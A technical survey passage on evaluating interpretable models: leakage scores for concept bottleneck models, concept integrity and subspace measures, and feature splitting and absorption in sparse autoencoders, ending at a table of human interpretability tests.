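Concept probabilities leak task information because each one depends on how far an image lies from the concept's decision boundary, so it also reflects roughly where the image lies among the others. In this data, the main direction of variation between images happens to predict parity with 86% accuracy, and both concept outputs correlated with it (−0.72 and −0.67). Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked task information in the same way.

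*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a classifier might score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, so the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. A hard CBM prevents this by passing on only yes/no values, but this usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute the drop to missing concepts and to encoders that predict each concept separately and so can't learn, for instance, that fur and scales exclude each other. They propose a side channel of extra yes/no units and an encoder that predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one.

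### The two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a learned concept ĉᵢ reveals about the task label y with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

Dividing the excess by the label's entropy H(y) expresses it as a fraction of the total information in the label. The overall score is the average over concepts.

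In their toy task, two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, are each present half the time, and y is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Three of the four combinations give "yes", so H(y) = 0.811 bits. If c₁ is present, y is certain. If it is absent, y depends on c₂, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the true c₁ carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y. A learned c₁ that encodes y completely carries all 0.811 bits, 0.5 more than the true c₁, so its CTL is 0.5 / 0.811 = 0.62.

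That is also the highest CTL possible here, because the true concept already supplies the other 38%. A concept that nearly determines the task can only get a low score, so evaluators should look at individual concepts as well as the average. Converting the score back into bits helps on tasks with many classes. For the 200 species in the CUB bird dataset, H(y) is about 7.6 bits, so a CTL of 0.05 looks small but means 0.38 extra bits per concept, which is most of the 0.47 bits that a yes/no concept found in one in ten images could carry.

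The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do, averaged over pairs. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it as follows, with a normalisation that differs slightly from the original:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

Suppose both learned concepts in the toy task encode y in addition to their own concept. Each then has three distinguishable values, "present", "absent but y is yes" and "absent and y is no", and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true concepts share no information, but the learned ones now share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Dividing by the entropies of the true labels instead would give 1.00, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers normalise in the same way. The true labels' entropies are also easier to work with,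 because the entropy of a continuous value depends on its units and can be negative.

Clipping at zero prevents a badly predicted concept from cancelling another concept's leakage, but loss and leakage in the same unit can still cancel. If a unit loses 0.1 bits about the task through wrong predictions and gains 0.1 bits through leakage, its CTL is zero.

### Estimating the information

Learned concepts are usually continuous, so their mutual information with a label has to be estimated. Bins can hide fine differences, as happened to the mutual information gap on the hand-built impure encoding. Parisini and colleagues use nearest neighbours instead. A standard estimator of this kind, for a continuous value and a class label, works in three steps:

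1. For each image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label.
2. Count the images of any label, m, within that distance.
3. Compute I ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − mean ψ(Nᵧ) − mean ψ(m), where N is the number of images, Nᵧ the number that share the image's label, and ψ the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm. Divide by ln 2 to get bits.

If nearby images nearly always share a label, m is hardly larger than k and the estimate is high. For two equal-sized groups that don't overlap, the true value is 1 bit. The formula gives 1.00 bits for 600 images but 1.13 for six, so small test sets can produce impossible values. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbours are often far away, so an estimate for a 16-number concept embedding is less reliable than one for a single probability.

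Repeating the calculation on subsamples of the test set is worthwhile. Clipping sets negative errors to zero and keeps positive ones, so even a representation without leakage will tend to score slightly above zero.

### Conditioning on the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that all learned concepts together add once all true concepts are known:

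I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, the evaluator trains one classifier to predict the task label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. The estimate is the difference between their average test losses.

In the toy task, this measure and the CTL can give very different answers. Suppose again that the learned c₁ encodes both its own concept and y:

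| Labelled concepts | CTL of c₁ | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Only c₁ | 0.62 | 0.50 bits |
| c₁ and c₂ | 0.62 | 0 bits |

When both concepts have labels, their true values already determine y, so nothing else can add information about it. The measure is therefore zero for any model with a complete concept set. This is a serious gap, because such a model can still fail when its concepts are corrected. The three concepts of the synthetic TabularToy dataset fully determine its task, but the logit CBM described earlier became much less accurate after its concepts were corrected.

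The conditional measure does better than the CTL when the signal is spread over several units. In the cat and dog example, suppose the lighting moves both scores up and down together by more than the gap between them. Each score alone is then a poor predictor of the species, so the CTL is low, but a classifier that receives both can still tell the species by comparing them. The ICL would also rise, because the two scores share information about the lighting. Another advantage of the conditional measure is that wrong concept predictions don't offset leakage, as they can in the CTL.

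Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on synthetic data in which they could set how many input features reached the learned concepts but not the true ones. They tested 30 levels of leakage under varying noise, sample sizes and numbers of concepts. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all configurations, most consistently when the classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees (XGBoost). Random forests often produced negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. These experiments show that the measure can rank models, but not that its values in bits are accurate. In a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs, the estimates also fell as λ rose, as the account of joint training predicts.

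### The intervention score and its limits

Parisini and colleagues compared leakage measures against an independent reference, the intervention score. This score is the accuracy gap between a label predictor trained on true concepts and the model's own label predictor when it receives fully corrected concepts.

Both predictors receive the same correct concepts, so if the second does worse, it has learned to rely on something that the corrections removed. This suggests leakage, although the evaluator should first rule out a badly fitted label predictor or, for logits, poorly chosen replacement values.

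A good score does not rule out leakage. A label predictor may respond correctly to exact zeros and ones and still use the difference between 0.96 and 0.99 in normal use. The score is even weaker evidence for concept embedding models (CEMs), because their corrected vectors can still carry leaked information.

### How well the scores predict failed interventions

Parisini and colleagues computed the correlation between each leakage measure and the intervention score in eight dataset settings. The table shows the results for CUB and for HAM10K, a collection of skin lesion images. OIS is the oracle impurity score from the purity tests.

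| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

On HAM10K, the OIS had almost no relationship with intervention outcomes. However, the ICL did not beat the OIS in every one of the eight settings, so its advantage is less secure than it appears in the table. The niche impurity score was a poor guide to leakage because it tended to fall as leakage rose.

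Even a correlation of 0.72 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some of that must come from the measure the CTL is compared with, which can miss leakage that the CTL detects. The correlations are good evidence that a high CTL is a warning sign, but they don't establish a threshold below which a model is safe.

A second test, which needs no interventions, uses hard CBMs. These have no leakage by construction, because they pass on yes/no values to a label predictor trained on the true labels. A leakage measure should therefore score them near zero, but the OIS was well above zero. By contrast, if the yes/no predictions match the labels, both differences in the CTL and ICL formulas are zero.

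"By construction" refers to what the label predictor has learned. The encoder's hard (yes/no) predictions can still carry extra information if its mistakes follow a pattern. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. A new label predictor trained on the hard predictions could exploit this extra information.

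### Causes and remedies

Several design choices encourage leakage, and each suggests a remedy.

**Weak concept supervision.** Lowering λ alone can make interventions fail, as the two equally accurate 3dshapes models showed. An evaluator who can retrain the model should try several values of λ and compare the leakage scores, since concept accuracy may not change with λ.

A concept representation with too much room can hide task information. In the TabularToy pair, only the model that passed logits on failed under intervention. Probabilities are safer than logits, and yes/no values are safer still.

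**A label predictor that is too simple can cause leakage.** Suppose the task is to detect whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor that receives yes/no values gets at most three of the four combinations right. If it receives logits instead, the encoder can encode the answer in their magnitudes. It might output (10, −1) or (−1, 10) when one concept is present, (−1, −1) when neither is, and (1, 1) when both are. Every sign is correct, so concept accuracy is perfect, and the label predictor can get every case right by checking whether the sum exceeds 5. A label predictor with a hidden layer could compute the answer from the concepts themselves, which removes this cause of leakage.

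**Missing concepts.** If the labelled concepts don't determine the task, the encoder can gain accuracy only by passing on something else. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to detect this:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This is the share of the information about y in the input x that the concepts contain. In the toy task with only c₁ labelled, it is 0.311 / 0.811 = 0.38. If it is low, the designer should look for more concepts before trying to suppress leakage.

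The safest design, a hard CBM with independent training, is also a useful baseline because its accuracy shows how well the labelled concepts alone predict the task label. However, it can be less accurate than other designs. In experiments on CUB by Galliamov and colleagues, a hard CBM with independent training classified 64.4% of the images correctly, compared with 70.8% for a jointly trained soft CBM. They propose a training penalty on the total information that the concepts retain about the image. The penalty raised the soft model's accuracy to about 72.7%, so limiting the information in a bottleneck need not lower accuracy. But it applies to all information about the image, including information about the concepts themselves, so evaluators still have to check whether leakage has fallen.

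### Leakage in concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in CEMs regardless of the hyperparameters they chose. Leakage can occur because a CEM computes its vectors from the image, so the active vector for "white wings" can differ between a gull and a tern. An intervention selects that vector but doesn't change its contents. If one entry encodes the species, the label predictor can still use it after the correction. A CEM can therefore respond well to interventions because they don't remove the leaked information, so its intervention score can't be used to measure leakage.

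Skirzyński and colleagues computed both leakage scores for four kinds of model with automatically discovered concepts. Besides a CBM and a CEM, they tested a ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and an ECBM, which scores combinations of inputs, concepts and labels.

| Score | ECBM | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
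| ICL | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

The CEM leaks nearly twice as much as the CBM by both scores, though the results come from a single training run. The ECBM's near-zero scores are misleading because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't require hidden task information in the concepts. Evaluators should therefore check that a model's predictions pass through its concepts before computing leakage scores.

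### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the CEM paper, has since argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that much of this leakage is intended. The paper starts from the fact that real concept lists are rarely complete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model limited to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, it has to receive the missing information some other way.

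The paper calls leakage benign if the representation can be split into a part that an intervention changes and a residual part, on two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The residual part carries all the information about the task that is in the input but missing from the labelled concepts.
- **Localisation.** What a concept contributes to the task sits in the part that the intervention changes, with no copy elsewhere.

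To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that trains the model to predict the task correctly after someone has corrected all its concepts. Ordinary CEM training does something similar by correcting randomly chosen concepts.

The main experiment used only 22 concepts on CUB. One model was a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units, trained with the extra loss term, and the other was a CBM with independent training.

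| | Hybrid CBM, extra loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |

After several corrections, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the independent CBM with all its concepts corrected. Its intervention score would therefore be negative, which would look excellent even though the model has a very large side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the label predictors of the hybrid and independent models weight their inputs. For each species, the two predictors shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, almost as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the extra loss term, the average was 2.01. The hybrid model apparently uses the 22 concepts much as the independent one does. But the comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of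 small weights on the unlabelled units can add up. Those units must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, which the displayed concepts don't explain.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would be much less accurate without explaining any more. This argument is persuasive for users who want an accurate classifier that accepts corrections. It is less helpful in the biopsy example, where the doctor needs to know whether a particular diagnosis is based on the nuclei. Havasi and colleagues' side channel is a compromise, since the user can average it out to see what the model predicts from the named concepts alone.

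### Corrections that make things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still perform much worse when someone corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions don't guarantee useful interventions, because an intervention's effect also depends on the label predictor, but the proof shows how much damage an intervention can do.

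It uses a known concept C, an unlabelled factor U and a task value Y = C + bU, where b is a number greater than 1. The residual part doesn't store U directly. It stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, and the label predictor works out U from the two. Suppose b = 3, both C and U are 1, and the model wrongly predicts C = 0:

1. The residual part records "different", because U is 1 and the prediction is 0.
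2. The label predictor infers U = 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3. The true value is 4, so the error is 1.
3. A person corrects C to 1. The residual part still records "different", so the label predictor now infers U = 0 and outputs 1. The error is 3.

The correction was right, but it changed how the label predictor used the residual part. The damage grows without limit as b increases, and the model gets closer to sufficiency as concept errors become rarer.

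In practice, nobody corrects every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also measured task loss when only some concepts had been corrected. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average task loss at any intermediate point was higher than before the first correction.

With the full-correction loss term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the task loss slightly, by 0.0019 on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful at some point. This percentage overstates the harm because each order has 49 intermediate points and any increase in loss counts, however small. The largest increase averaged only 0.0054. However, these are averages over the test images, and an individual prediction can worsen far more.

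Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every sampled correction that increases the loss. This reduced the largest increase in loss to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%. Corrections did more harm in models whose concept sets left more of the task unexplained, both partway through the sequence and at the end.

The experiments cover only hybrid CBMs, so they don't show how often a CEM behaves this way. The test works on any model that accepts corrections, and it doesn't require mutual information estimates. The evaluator corrects concepts in a few hundred random orders, or in the order a real user would check them, then reports both the largest increase in task loss and the result after all corrections.

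## Measuring whether one concept is scattered across many features

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can predict "black wings" correctly while using fifty internal features, half of which also respond to beaks. The purity and leakage scores would not reveal this, because they are computed from the value or vector that the model passes on, not from the features that produce it. This matters for monitoring or editing the concept inside the network, because someone who finds one of the fifty features could easily mistake it for the whole concept.

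### Grouping the filters behind each concept

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue call a concept intact if the filters that support it form one group and the group concentrates on that concept. A filter is a unit of an image network that looks for one pattern everywhere in the image. The procedure has six steps:

1. Average each filter's response over each image, which gives one number per filter and image.
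2. Correlate each filter's numbers with each concept's labels and drop the sign. The result is the filter's selectivity for that concept.
3. Cluster the filters into K groups, so that filters whose responses rise and fall together share a group. This step uses no labels. The main experiments use K = 16.
4. Compute **group coherence (GC)**. For each group, find the concept with the highest average selectivity. Divide each filter's selectivity for that concept by its selectivity for its own best concept. Average over the filters in each group, then over groups.
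5. Compute **concept coverage (CC)**. For each concept, list the relevant filters, which are those with a selectivity above 0.3 (or roughly the top fifth, if none exceeds 0.3). Find the group with the highest average selectivity for the concept, and record the share of the relevant filters it contains. Average over concepts.
6. Compute the **concept integrity score**, CIS = √(GC · CC).

Take four filters in two groups:

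| Filter | Group | Selectivity for wings | Selectivity for beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Group A's concept is wings, and both its filters respond most to wings, so its coherence is 1. Group B averages 0.30 for wings and 0.55 for beak, so its concept is beak. Filter 3 has a ratio of 1 and filter 4 has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives group B a coherence of 0.9. GC is therefore 0.95.

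Filters 1, 2 and 4 are relevant to wings, and two of the three are in group A. Filters 3 and 4 are relevant to the beak, and both are in group B. CC is (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.83, and CIS is √(0.95 · 0.83) = 0.89. Filter 4 lowers both scores because it is relevant to wings but is in group B.

### Accurate models with scattered concepts

Huang and colleagues compared a CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and their own variant, the LDCBM, which adds a loss term to the CBM. This term is lower when filters correlate more with others in their group than with filters outside it.

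| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | CIS | GC | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.908 | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.409 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.915 | 0.688 | 0.362 | 0.759 | 0.172 |
| CUB | LDCBM | 0.906 | 0.687 | 0.617 | 0.858 | 0.443 |
| AwA2 | CBM | 0.933 | 0.754 | 0.406 | 0.681 | 0.243 |
| AwA2 | CEM | 0.941 | 0.774 | 0.353 | 0.717 | 0.174 |
| AwA2 | LDCBM | 0.935 | 0.759 | 0.439 | 0.730 | 0.264 |
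| CelebA | CBM | 0.911 | 0.512 | 0.341 | 0.789 | 0.148 |
| CelebA | CEM | 0.913 | 0.532 | 0.367 | 0.779 | 0.173 |
| CelebA | LDCBM | 0.913 | 0.532 | 0.403 | 0.789 | 0.206 |

On CUB and AwA2, the CEM predicts concepts and classes more accurately than the CBM but has a lower CIS. Although its groups are more coherent, each concept is more scattered across them. On CUB, a concept's main group contains on average 17% of the filters relevant to that concept, compared with 41% in the CBM. On CelebA, the models' accuracy and CIS rankings do not conflict.

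The LDCBM's lead is weaker evidence than it looks because its extra loss acts on the same filter correlations that the metric uses for clustering, in the same layer and with the same number of groups.

GC also works poorly for correlated concepts. If two concepts occur in nearly the same bird species, a filter will be almost equally selective for both, and its ratio will be close to 1 whichever of them the group represents. With 16 groups and the usual 112 CUB concepts, most concepts must share a group even if they are uncorrelated, and CC does not penalise this.

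The scores depend heavily on K. For the LDCBM on CUB:

| Score | 8 groups | 16 groups | 32 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.985 |
| CC | 0.511 | 0.443 | 0.294 | 0.149 |
| CIS | 0.693 | 0.617 | 0.502 | 0.383 |

Some of this follows from the definitions. CC would be 1 for any network if all filters formed one group, and GC would be 1 if each filter had its own group. If filters were assigned at random to equal groups, each group would contain about 12.5% of a concept's relevant filters at K = 8 but only 1.6% at K = 64, so the same CC is further above chance at a higher K. Huang and colleagues varied K only for the LDCBM, so the results don't show whether the CEM would stay below the CBM with other groupings. An evaluator should compare models at several values of K and recompute the scores with shuffled group assignments to estimate the chance level.

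### Does integrity predict behaviour?

Huang and colleagues ran three behavioural tests. In one, they masked the background of each image and recorded the relative drop in task accuracy:

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 44.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| CEM | 48.5% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| LDCBM | 41.5% | 28.6% | 30.4% |

On CUB and AwA2, models with lower coverage lost more. But on CelebA, the CEM lost more than the CBM even though the CEM had higher CC and CIS. Concept accuracy fell by only 3–6%, and fell less in the CEM than in the CBM on all three datasets, including the two where the CEM had the lower CIS. The LDCBM seems to depend less on the background, but CIS does not reliably predict which of the other two models depends on it more.

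The intervention test is also ambiguous. Correcting concepts helped the plain CBM most, the LDCBM nearly as much, and the CEM less, while wrong corrections hurt the LDCBM more than the CEM. Huang and colleagues associate a stronger response with a higher CIS, but the CBM gained more from corrections than the LDCBM despite having a lower CIS on every dataset. The type of bottleneck may explain the pattern better, since the CBM and the LDCBM pass on a single number for each concept, whereas a CEM passes on a vector that can still carry other information after a correction.

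The third test trained the models on CUB with only 10% of the concept labels. The LDCBM kept 92% of its full-label task accuracy (0.635 of 0.687), the CEM kept 86% and the CBM kept 16%. The models rank in the same order on GC, but not on CC or CIS. A plausible reason is that a few labels are enough to match a concept to a group of filters that already respond similarly. Leakage could also keep task accuracy high when concept labels are scarce, but the experiment did not measure leakage.

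All these figures come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues describe the links as associations, not causes. Changing only the training schedule cut the LDCBM's CIS on CUB from 0.617 to about 0.37, well below the plain CBM's score. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore deserve little weight until someone repeats the runs.

### Concepts spread over directions

A count of filters can miss a concept that lies along a direction combining many of them. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, evaluate concept subspaces, sets of directions meant to hold one concept. They split each activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then train linear classifiers on each part.

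| Measure | What the classifier predicts | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept, from inside | As accurate as with the whole activation |
| Outside accuracy | The concept, from outside | No better than guessing the commonest class |
| Purity | Another concept, from inside | As many errors as guessing |
| Interference | Another concept, from outside | No more errors than with the whole activation |

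Retention and outside accuracy together measure containment. Naowarat and colleagues call outside accuracy "leakage", but it is unrelated to hidden task information. Their purity measure is stricter than the oracle impurity score because it does not adjust for correlations between concepts in the data.

High retention doesn't show that a subspace contains every copy of a concept. Suppose a network stores a concept twice, once in each of two directions. A subspace containing only one of them has perfect retention, but deleting that subspace leaves the concept fully readable from the other direction.

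Naowarat and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a language model, which they tested on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They used separate data to find the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. A gender subspace found by ordinary logistic regression had a retention of 99.3%, but a classifier could still predict gender from the rest of the activation with 98.7% accuracy. A subspace found by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, had the same retention, but accuracy on the rest of the activation was only 58.6%, where guessing gives 53.5%. Both subspaces came from the same network, so a claim about where a concept is located depends on the method used to find it.

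The measures are not symmetric either. Removing LEACE's gender subspace raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A subspace for 28 professions has many more directions than one for two genders, so it has more chances to overlap with other concepts.

Speaker identity is spread widely in HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional activations. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace from 1,172 people and tested it on 40 others. The last column shows how often a classifier misidentified speech sounds from the subspace alone, so higher is better.

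| Dimensions of subspace | Retention | Outside accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% |
| Ideal | 80.0% | 2.7% | 92.1% |

A subspace needs hundreds of dimensions to contain the information about the speaker, and at that size it also contains most of the information about the sounds, so no size captures the first while leaving out the second. Before applying these measures, an evaluator should check that the whole activation predicts the concept well. If the network barely represents the concept, accuracy outside the subspace will be low whichever subspace is chosen, and this would be mistaken for a good result.

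### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to undo this spreading by giving each concept its own feature. But a concept that has one feature in a small SAE often has several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B with two features for words beginning with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. They consider such splits mostly harmless because both features are easy to find and interpret.

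Feature absorption is more troublesome. In another SAE for the same model, one feature responded to most words beginning with S (F1 score 0.81) but not to "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component, switching off the "short" feature had no significant effect.

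SAE training rewards this arrangement because it penalises total activation. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and the word "short". Ignoring everything else about the words, suppose the network represents "sun" as s and "short" as s + t.

- **Separate features.** One feature detects s and another detects t. Both are active on "short", with a total activation of 2.
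- **Absorption.** The S feature computes the activation's component along s minus its component along t, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The "short" feature has the direction s + t. It alone is active on "short", with an activation of 1, and it reconstructs the word perfectly.

Suppose 20% of inputs are other S-words and 5% are "short". The average total activation is 0.20 + 0.05 · 2 = 0.30 with separate features and 0.25 with absorption. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the training loss favours absorption. (Many SAEs force every direction to have length 1. The "short" feature then needs an activation of 1.41, and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30.)

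Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another, more general feature. When the general feature varied in strength, its SAE feature sometimes stayed weakly active instead of switching off. They call this partial absorption.

### Measuring absorption

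The original metric uses the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known:

1. Train a linear probe on the language model's activations to recognise words beginning with a given letter.
2. Find the SAE features that represent the letter. Start with a classifier that uses only the best feature, and add features as long as each one raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. Every added feature counts as a split.
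3. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these main features are silent.
4. For each such word, estimate how much switching off each SAE feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. Count an absorption if the most influential feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
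5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe identified correctly.

If the probe detects 400 S-words, the main feature does not activate on 60 of them, and 20 of those 60 pass step 4, the absorption rate is 20/400, or 5%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Rates were higher in SAEs with wider dictionaries or sparser activations. The metric probably underestimates the problem, since it misses words where several features share the absorption or the main feature is weakly active. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to another position in the text, so switching off features at the word itself has little effect.

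In *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the metric to every layer and added partial absorption. Their version measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the thresholds. If the main features contribute less than the activation's total along that direction, the mean absorption score counts the contributions of up to three other features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. Full absorption requires the main features to be inactive and a single other feature to contribute at least 40% of the total. Suppose the total is 10, and the S feature contributes 4 and the "short" feature 5. The original metric records no absorption because the S feature is active, but the mean score counts the 5.

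Published absorption scores vary widely. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores of 36.3 ± 20.2 at layer 10, 33.1 ± 19.4 at layer 14 and 26.3 ± 23.7 at layer 18. If the ± figures are standard deviations across letters, which SAEBench also computes, scores vary far more between letters than between layers. An evaluator should therefore look at the scores for individual letters rather than rely on the mean.

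Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, except in the Matryoshka SAE, where it worsened only slightly. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so a small set of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own before more specific ones are added. Absorption fell when more features were active at once, so a comparison between SAEs is fair only if they have similar numbers of active features.

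### What has changed in 2026

The first-letter task is a narrow test, because an SAE that does well on it may still absorb "mammal" into "pig". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the first-letter task and counts a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 score exceeds 0.4.

Researchers also score newer SAE designs on feature composition, the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and that of its closest neighbour, averaged over all features. The training method in *C²R* (2026) had the lowest absorption and composition of the methods compared, including on a model with 8 billion parameters. Composition needs no labels, and absorption raises it. In the example above, the cosine similarity between the S and "short" directions rises from 0 to 0.71 after absorption.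 But a general feature and a specific one might reasonably have similar directions, and this would worsen the composition score too.

It is still unclear how reliable the absorption metric is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited several SAEBench metrics but left out absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality.

### When splitting is legitimate structure

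People also sort concepts into general and specific ones. An SAE with features for "tennis", "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" is not necessarily flawed, provided that "tennis" stays active when the others are. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into metrics for parent features and their children. They judge how specific a feature is by its monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate it are.

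Suppose "tennis" has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four images, and its only child, "tennis racket", has activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.

| Metric | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | Is the child more specific than the parent? | – |
| Sibling similarity | Do the children's top images resemble one another? | – |
| Activation implication | When the child is active, how often is the parent? | 2/3 |
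| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often is the parent at least as strong? | 1/2 |
| Refinement frequency | When the parent is active, how often is any child? | 2/3 |
| Conditional correlation | When any child is active, do parent and strongest child rise together? | −1 |

On the first image, the "tennis" feature is inactive although the racket feature is active. This is ordinary, or "hard", absorption. The correlation of −1 shows what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent feature weakens as the child feature gets stronger. A test that only checks whether features are on or off would miss soft absorption.

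They trained six kinds of SAE on activations from three image encoders. Most SAEs have no explicit hierarchy, so they built one. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. This rule guarantees a high activation implication score. Pairs with severe hard absorption never enter the hierarchy, so an evaluator should also report how many features the hierarchy includes.

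For the image encoder CLIP, a standard SAE's hierarchy included about a third of its features. Children were usually more specific than their parents and resembled their siblings, but the strengths of parent and child activations were often inconsistent. A Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels did better and produced the only hierarchy with many features below the second level. A Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, the type that did well on absorption in SAEBench, learned mostly abstract features with no clear order from general to specific. The two studies used different kinds of data, but the contrast suggests that low absorption alone does not make a hierarchy meaningful.

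H-SAE's design fixes the hierarchy in advance, so its parent and child features consistently activate together. Forcing this joint activation rarely made the children more specific than their parents, and many child features had no recognisable meaning.

Grandien and colleagues checked the abstractness metric against ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy, and it rated the child class as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. This supports the metric as a test of generality, but the four activation metrics had no comparable check.

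Sibling similarity cannot detect duplicates, because two copies of the same feature get the highest possible similarity score. An evaluator can find them by dividing the number of images that activate both siblings by the number that activate at least one. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels, this overlap with the closest sibling exceeded 0.5 for about 1,700 features on CLIP. Some of its apparent refinements may therefore be the same concept split into near-copies.

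The same SAE also grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under one parent. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and these scenes are close together in its internal space because of the word "pool". The similarity scores come from that same space, so they are unlikely to reveal the problem, but a person looking at the images would notice it at once.

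## Asking people whether a dimension has one meaning

Human tests turn people's impressions of a dimension into scores, without any need for concept labels.

| Test | What a judge sees | What the evaluator scores | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A dimension's top examples and one outsider | How often judges pick the outsider | 1/6 with six items |
| Completion | Top examples, then several candidates | How often judges pick the candidate from the same dimension | 1 / number of candidates |
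| Naming | Top examples | How similar the judges' names are | Similarity after shuffling names between dimensions |
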